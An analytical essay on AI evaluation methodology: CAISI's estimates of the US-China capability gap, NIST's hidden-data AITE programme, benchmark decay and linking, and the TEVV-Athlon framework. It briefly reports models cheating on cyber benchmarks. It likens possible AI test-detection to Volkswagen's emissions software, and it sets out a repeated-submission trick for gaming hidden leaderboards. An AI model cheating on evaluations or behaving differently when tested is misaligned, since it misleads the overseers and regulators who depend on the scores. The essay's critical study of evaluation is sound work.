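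CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. The July scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 on these tests match those from May, so CAISI probably did not retest these two models with the new prompt. GLM-5.2's small lead over DeepSeek V4 on two of the three mathematics tests could come entirely from the prompt.

An agency that wants to report a trend should keep some benchmarks the same and publish the new result both with and without the changes. National statistics offices do this when they revise the basket of goods behind an inflation index. CAISI could have refitted the May data, leaving out the abstract reasoning results, and reported how far behind DeepSeek V4 would then have been.

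Flaws in older benchmarks can also affect new scores. CAISI still uses Cybench and its own version of CVE-Bench to place earlier models on the scale. Its researchers had found models cheating on both benchmarks, and the July assessment does not mention a correction.

### Kimi K3's score from 41 tasks

CAISI fits a separate item response model for cyber abilities alone. By this measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, so GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber, compared with six months overall.

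In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3's combined cyber score comes from only one benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what UK AISI and CAISI could run. The other models' scores come from more tasks in more areas of cybersecurity, so the chart shows a wider confidence interval for Kimi K3.

A wider interval allows for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at this kind of task. CAISI's July results show how large that error can be. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were almost equal on ExploitBench, at 38.1 and 40.7 per cent, but scored 48.4 and 70.5 per cent on the hacking puzzles. Anyone who judged Opus 4.8 by ExploitBench alone would have overestimated its general cyber ability.

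The individual results are more useful than the combined score. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, and the two institutes do not explain the difference. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. If the 41 attempts were independent, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 41 about 5 per cent of the time.

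The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A model can therefore take over a weakly defended network without being able to write the most advanced exploits, and a single cyber score would hide this difference. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

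CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests, so the capability gap does not reliably show how much help an attacker can get from each model. The public version of GPT-5.5 has these safeguards, while GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten exploit tasks, so a criminal might get more help from GLM-5.2 even though it is the weaker model.

### Other estimates of the gap

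The research group Epoch AI combines cyber benchmarks into its own index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2. With CAISI's figures included, the estimates range from four to eight months.

The agreement between the two figures makes a large error in CAISI's method less likely, but Epoch compares open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons are nearly the same for now because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. They would differ more if an American company released a leading open model.

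Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent.

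A gap of 3 or 6 per cent and a gap of eight months can describe the same models, though the first sounds much smaller. In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4's average is 4 per cent below GPT-5.5's in mathematics and science, and 40 per cent below it in cyber, software and abstract reasoning. Someone who used only the mathematics and science tests would report that the two models were nearly equal.

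The percentage gap between models also shrinks as benchmarks become saturated. Suppose an American model scores 80 per cent and a Chinese one 60, a relative gap of 25 per cent. A year later they score 98 and 95 per cent, a relative gap of only 3 per cent. Yet the American model's odds of success have barely changed relative to the Chinese model's, falling from 2.7 to 2.6 times as high. Measuring the gap in months or odds avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer CAISI's approach.

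### CAISI's interest in the result

CAISI measures the gap between American and Chinese AI for a government that wants American AI to win, and it also helps to promote American AI. When the U.S. Department of Commerce founded the centre in June 2025, its tasks included assessing adversaries' AI and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists the centre's focus areas, which include tracking strategic competition between the United States and China and shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI.

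When NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The scores were less one-sided than he suggested. In CAISI's December table, DeepSeek V3.1 scored far below GPT-5 on the cyber benchmark Cybench (40.0 against 73.5 per cent) but almost matched it on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro (89.0 against 89.8 per cent).

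The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October 2026 that Lutnick had invited the White House's science and technology head, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. The invitation reportedly came about six months earlier, around the time of the DeepSeek V4 evaluation. In April the centre's new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. An evaluator without a secure leader is in a weaker position to publish results that the White House dislikes.

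CAISI has published several results that favour Chinese companies, which is good evidence against the suspicion that it tilts its scores. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests, although its 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek's models worse on cost. It called Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that none of the publicly available attacks could hijack it when it worked as an agent. CAISI also used Z.ai's own prompt, which raised the company's scores. Outsiders can check much of the work, because most of the benchmarks are public and Z.ai offers its models for download, as on the page for *GLM-5.3*.

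The government also has conflicting interests in the size of the gap. An official who wants to boast about American technology would like a large gap, while one who wants tighter export controls or a bigger budget for testing might prefer a small one.

Selective publication is a more serious concern than false scores. Since the centre took its present form in June 2025, every model assessment on NIST's list has been of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. According to NIST's presentation, the centre's agreements with partners, including leading AI companies, provide for confidential sharing of results, which helps the companies improve their safeguards. So the public learns in detail how GLM-5.2 handles dangerous requests, while an American company can receive similar findings in private. Confidentiality is reasonable before a model is released, because the centre needs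 it to get early access, but it is harder to justify once the model is on sale.

The estimate of how many months behind a model is seems credible as a rough range, but readers have to trust CAISI most on PortBench, the private test it relies on to contradict developers' claims about coding. CAISI could let AISI run PortBench on the same models and publish the scores AISI gets. The two institutes already share tests and results, as they did for Kimi K3, and AISI doesn't report to the White House.

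## Hidden data, expiring metrics and locally built tests

CAISI's private coding benchmark is useful only while its tasks stay secret and the leading models still fail some of them. Three proposals from the summer of 2026 address this problem. NIST began testing models on hidden data from outside organisations. Three scholars argued that officials should expect every metric to fail and plan for it. In a draft, NIST advised each organisation to build its own assessment.

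### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026, extending the approach of its face recognition tests to other fields. The programme's road map (NIST, 2026) describes two groups of participants. Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit AI models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, so data providers learn how well AI performs their task, and model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data.

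The road map has four phases. In the first, NIST will accept very few additional tests and models while it works out its procedures. In the second, it will accept a small number to increase the variety of tasks, and in the third, a large number. In the fourth, it will keep adding tests as new needs arise. NIST gives no dates, but it eventually wants hundreds of tasks and a fully automated process. In the early phases it will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add, which could favour tasks with short, clear answers.

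The three opening tasks all use images. In the quantum dot task, the model receives part of a diagram of a device's electrical response and outputs the probabilities that it shows zero, one or two quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons). In the genome task, the model receives an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of variants (places where a person's DNA differs from a reference), and labels the whole list correct or incorrect. In the public safety task, it labels three frames from a video as showing a public safety event or not.

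By mid-August NIST had published results for one system, an open model from autumn 2025 listed as "Example Model 1". NIST does not appear to have added others by the start of December. The scores in the table come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, and the number of trials comes from its *AITE Overview*. Lower scores are better. The last column shows what a model could score without looking at the images.

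| Task | Trials | Example model's score (95% confidence interval) | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.5 |
| Public safety | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | Depends on the weights |

On the first two tasks, the example model scored worse than a model could without using the input at all. In the quantum test, NIST (2026) averages the squared differences between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones. A model that always answers one-third for each state has an error of ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²)/3, or 0.22, when the correct state is certain, and less when it isn't. The example model may still have learned something from the images, because this measure also penalises overconfidence. A model that always puts 100 per cent on one state, and is right 60 per cent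 of the time, picks the correct state much more often than chance but has an error of 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.27.

The genome score in NIST (2026) is the average of how often the model accepts a list that contains a mistake and how often it rejects a correct list. A model that always gives the same answer has error rates of 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The example model scored 0.56 over 10,000 trials, which is too far above 0.5 to be chance, and reversing all its answers would have improved the score to 0.44. NIST chose difficult regions of the genome, so the images may have misled the model in a consistent way.

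The public safety score looks much better, but its meaning depends on how NIST weights missed events and false alarms. If false alarms had 95 per cent of the weight, a system that never raised an alarm would score 0.05 and beat the example model. NIST's results table would be easier to interpret if it included the weights and a no-skill score for each task.

NIST calculates the confidence intervals by bootstrapping. In the usual version of this method, a computer draws a new set of trials at random from the original ones, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score, repeats both steps many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

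### What hidden data prevents

Hidden data is a strong defence against contamination. The quantum and genome datasets date from April 2026, so a model from autumn 2025 can't have trained on them. Organisations can also supply data that they could never publish. NIST says it posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it, which should prevent the selective publication that distorted Chatbot Arena.

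A developer can still learn about a hidden test by entering it repeatedly, which is partly why NIST allows only one face recognition entry every four months. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no items, and a developer submits 100 programs that answer at random but always give the same answer to the same item. By luck, some score above 50 per cent and some below. The developer reverses the answers of those below 50 per cent and builds a final program that gives the majority answer of the 100 on each item. Its expected score on the test is about 71 per cent, although it would get only 50 per cent on new items. With *k* submissions and *n* items, the expected test score is about Φ(0.8 × √(*k*/*n*)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

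The same trick works less well on larger tests. It would give 62 per cent on a yes-or-no test with 641 items and 53 per cent on one with 10,000. NIST would probably notice 100 nonsense programs, but it might not notice 100 slightly different versions of a real model. AITE's road map queues models first come, first served, and sets no limit on repeat entries. Under the face recognition rule, a developer would need 33 years to make 100 entries. AITE should have a similar limit before it opens to many developers.

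Hiding the test data also doesn't broaden what a narrow task measures. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns people not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. A model that recognises quantum dots in a diagram may be unable to adjust the voltages of a real device.

Entry is voluntary, so developers who expect a poor result can choose not to enter. NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. Developers of leading closed models, who rarely give outsiders a copy, may still decline to enter. Without them, the best model on a leaderboard could be far behind the best model in existence.

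Outsiders can't inspect the items either. Four experts checked the quantum labels by eye, but an expert only spot-checked the genome data, after earlier work had validated the method. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now heads the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable. One of his examples is an OpenAI system that produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check. Unsolved problems can safely be public because developers can't train a model on answers that nobody has found. Most benchmarks have known answers, so they lack this protection.

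Keeping a test secret also doesn't keep it difficult. AISI's newest cyber range was the hardest it had built, but *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat it.

### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, accepts that harder questions and hidden datasets are necessary but argues that they help only temporarily. Developers organise their work around tests, so a test changes the systems it measures. The essay compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and altered the car's performance during them. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it if its training rewards whatever scores well.

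Gasser and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that this decay is inevitable and that models adapt to an evaluation while it is happening. Running a test does not normally change a model's weights. The developer has to use the results afterwards to train the model further or to choose between versions, and an evaluator can make this harder by hiding the test items and limiting how often developers can enter. Some metrics, such as accuracy at predicting unpublished protein structures, are also hard to raise without real improvement. It is still sensible to plan for decay, because an agency loses less by preparing a replacement too early than by relying on a broken test.

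One of their three design principles, "metrics pluralism", is to use several measures that constrain each other instead of one combined score. Their example is automated hiring, where an employer might measure accuracy, equal selection rates and stable performance across groups of applicants. The table shows invented results for two versions of a hiring program.

| Version | Accuracy | Women's selection rate as a share of men's | Accuracy in the weakest region | Average |
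|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 82% | 95% | 78% | 85% |
| New | 95% | 70% | 93% | 86% |

The average rises by a point while women's chance of selection falls sharply relative to men's. An employer who requires at least 75 per cent on every measure would reject the new version. CAISI's single capability score can hide differences in the same way.

When there are several measures, someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against fairness, and a vendor can advertise whichever result looks best. NIST tried a compromise in a pilot programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which combined different kinds of results in "measurement trees" (NIST, 2025). A reader can start from a tree's summary and follow the branches down to the separate measures.

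### Deciding that a metric has failed

Gasser and colleagues want oversight bodies to check regularly whether each metric still tracks what it is supposed to track. They list four warning signs: a benchmark suddenly saturates, the best systems' scores converge, scores improve without better real-world results, and evidence of contamination appears.

Contamination casts doubt on scores that an agency has already published, but sudden saturation may only mean that models have improved. That is the likely explanation for AISI's cyber range, since its design was new and no public solutions existed. AISI needs a harder test, but it has no reason to withdraw the result.

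Comparing scores with real outcomes is more informative. Suppose three models score 40, 55 and 70 per cent on the invented network-repair test and fix 30, 42 and 55 per cent of the faults in real networks. Two years later, three new models score 80, 88 and 95 per cent on the test but fix 56, 55 and 57 per cent of real faults. Models with higher scores no longer reliably fix more faults, so a buyer should stop using the test to choose between them. The evaluator would also need to check that real faults had not become harder, for instance because AI had already fixed the easy ones. These comparisons need data on systems in use, and Gasser and colleagues point out that governments and companies have put much less effort into collecting it than into tests before release.

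They also propose sunset clauses, under which a benchmark becomes invalid after a set period unless someone shows that it still works. This would shift the burden of proof to those who want to keep the benchmark. At present, a familiar benchmark tends to stay in use until critics discredit it, and sometimes even after that.

However, a fixed period would suit few tests. Two years would be far too long for AISI's cyber range and might be too short for a test that still separates the leading models. An agency could set an expiry date but review the test early if, say, two models score above 90 per cent. It would need a budget for these reviews, or good tests would expire because nobody had checked them.

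The essay is vague about who should decide. It describes a body that mainly evaluates evaluations, which could be a regulator, standards organisation, university laboratory, audit firm or civil society group, and leaves the details to governance scholars. All of these bodies may have a stake in the decision. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes model builders who game a metric from evaluators who game their audience. A test's author and the developer at the top of its ranking would want the test to survive, while a developer at the bottom would welcome its expiry.

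The history of the Hubble Space Telescope, which Gasser and colleagues recount, is a good argument for independent review. Before the launch in 1990, badly calibrated instruments indicated that the main mirror had the right shape. Nobody made an effective independent check, and the telescope took blurred pictures until astronauts repaired it in 1993. Before the first results come in, an evaluator could publish the conditions for retiring an AI benchmark. People who neither wrote the test nor compete in it could then decide whether those conditions have been met.

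### How to link an old test to a new one

Replacing a test can make it hard to compare scores over time. If last year's best model scored 90 per cent and this year's best scores 60 per cent on a harder test, the two figures don't show whether AI improved. Gasser and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but educational testers have long dealt with it by using some of the same questions in both tests or giving both tests to the same people.

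In the item response model that CAISI uses, only the difference between ability θ and difficulty δ matters, so each test can have its own zero point. Linking two tests means finding the distance between their zero points.

An evaluator who uses shared items puts some old items, called anchors, into the new test. The items themselves have not changed, so a difference in their average estimated difficulty gives the shift:

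θ(old scale) = θ(new scale) + average anchor δ(old scale) − average anchor δ(new scale)

Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the old scale and −0.9 on the new one, where most other items are harder. The shift is 1.3, so a new model with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has an ability of 2.3 on the old one. If last year's best model had an ability of 1.8 on the old scale, the new model's ability is 0.5 higher, and its odds of solving any given item are about 1.6 times as high (e^0.5).

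Leaked anchors make progress look faster than it is. If models have memorised some of them, the anchors seem easier and their average difficulty on the new scale might fall to −1.4. The shift then becomes 1.8 and the apparent improvement doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. Evaluators can look for anchors whose difficulty has changed more than the others' and drop them, but this won't help if all the anchors have leaked to the same extent.

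The alternative is to run the same models on both tests. Suppose two older models have abilities of 1.2 and 1.8 on the old scale and −0.2 and 0.6 on the new one. The shifts are 1.4 and 1.2, which average 1.3. The evaluator doesn't need to reuse any items, but must still have access to the older models and run them with comparable tools and limits. Open-weight models help because an evaluator can keep a copy after the developer stops offering them.

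Linking works only if the tests overlap in difficulty. If every older model fails the entire new test, the evaluator learns that the new test is harder but not by how much. Agencies should therefore introduce a replacement while the old test still separates models. Errors also build up over successive links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, four links have a combined standard error of 0.4 (0.2 × √4), almost as large as the improvement in the example. The two tests must also measure much the same ability. A shift calculated between a chemistry quiz and a hacking test would depend heavily on which models the evaluator used to link them.

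AITE will need such links because NIST plans to add more complex tasks as models improve. NIST has given the first datasets version numbers, which help readers avoid comparing scores from different tests. It could also keep the early models, with their developers' permission, and run them on each new version of the datasets.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework

In August 2026 NIST published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), for organisations that want to assess AI for their own purposes. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's objectives. The assessment is called a TEVV-Athlon, where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation puts AI systems through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure.

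Marks (2026) names the four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The table applies them to an invented city considering a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefits.

| Stage | What the organisation does | The city's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | States its objectives and plans the assessment around them | Wants fewer residents to lose money because of wrong advice |
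| Define and construct | Decides what to measure and how | Chooses accuracy and clarity, and prepares 100 past enquiries and a trial |
| Apply and measure | Runs the tests and collects data | Staff mark the answers, and 200 residents try the chatbot |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Interprets the results to support a decision | Finds good advice on eligibility but poor advice on appeals, and sends appeals to staff |

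A general knowledge benchmark probably wouldn't have revealed the problem with appeals. A developer also can't easily train a model for a test that each buyer writes in private. According to Marks, the draft discusses Goodhart's law and recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions.

Marks, a technology risk consultant, approves of the lack of a standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He warns that they could turn TEVV-Athlon into a checklist too, and suggests that managers ask what an evaluation did not test.

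This flexibility makes results hard to compare. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". If one city reports 92 per cent accuracy on past enquiries and another reports 78 per cent in a trial with residents, nobody can tell whether the first has a better chatbot or an easier test.

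Vendors can also advertise the best result from many separate tests. Suppose 50 cities each test the same chatbot on 100 questions of equal difficulty, and its true accuracy is 85 per cent. Each result has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so the best of the 50 will average about 93 per cent (85 + 2.25 × 3.6). If the tests also differ in difficulty, the best result will be even higher.

Some organisations may write easy tests on purpose. A city that has already signed a contract has little reason to look for failures, and a small town may not have the staff to build a good test. Cities could reduce these problems by including a common set of questions in all their tests, which would make local results easier to compare. Each city could still add questions about its own rules.

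### Conflicts and a possible combination

AITE and TEVV-Athlon differ on who chooses the metric. AITE gives every model the same data and scoring rule so that readers can compare models. But one set of weights for public safety events can't suit both a chemical plant that must not miss a fire and a small police force that can't respond to many false alarms. TEVV-Athlon would let each choose its own weights, which would leave no common ranking.

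The measurement-trap argument is hard to reconcile with parts of both programmes. Gasser and colleagues want social scientists and affected communities to help scrutinise measurements, but neither group can find a biased question in a dataset that NIST keeps hidden. Gasser and colleagues also want standing checks, which depend on comparing results across many systems and over time. If 50 organisations use 50 unrelated tests and change them every year, no one will be able to see that a metric has stopped working.

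Even so, organisations could combine the three approaches. A hospital could follow the TEVV-Athlon stages to design a test of how well AI reads its scans, and then offer the data to AITE. NIST would run several models on the test, which the hospital might not be able to afford, and the hospital would see how they compare on the task it cares about. NIST could set a review date for the dataset and limit how often each developer may enter. When the test expired, NIST could publish most of the items for outsiders to check for errors, and keep the rest secret as anchors for the next version. If privacy law ruled out publishing the scans, independent reviewers could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

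AITE's rules for data providers already allow the first part of this plan. But the programme is in its initial phase and accepts very few new tests, so for now most organisations that build a test will have to run it themselves.
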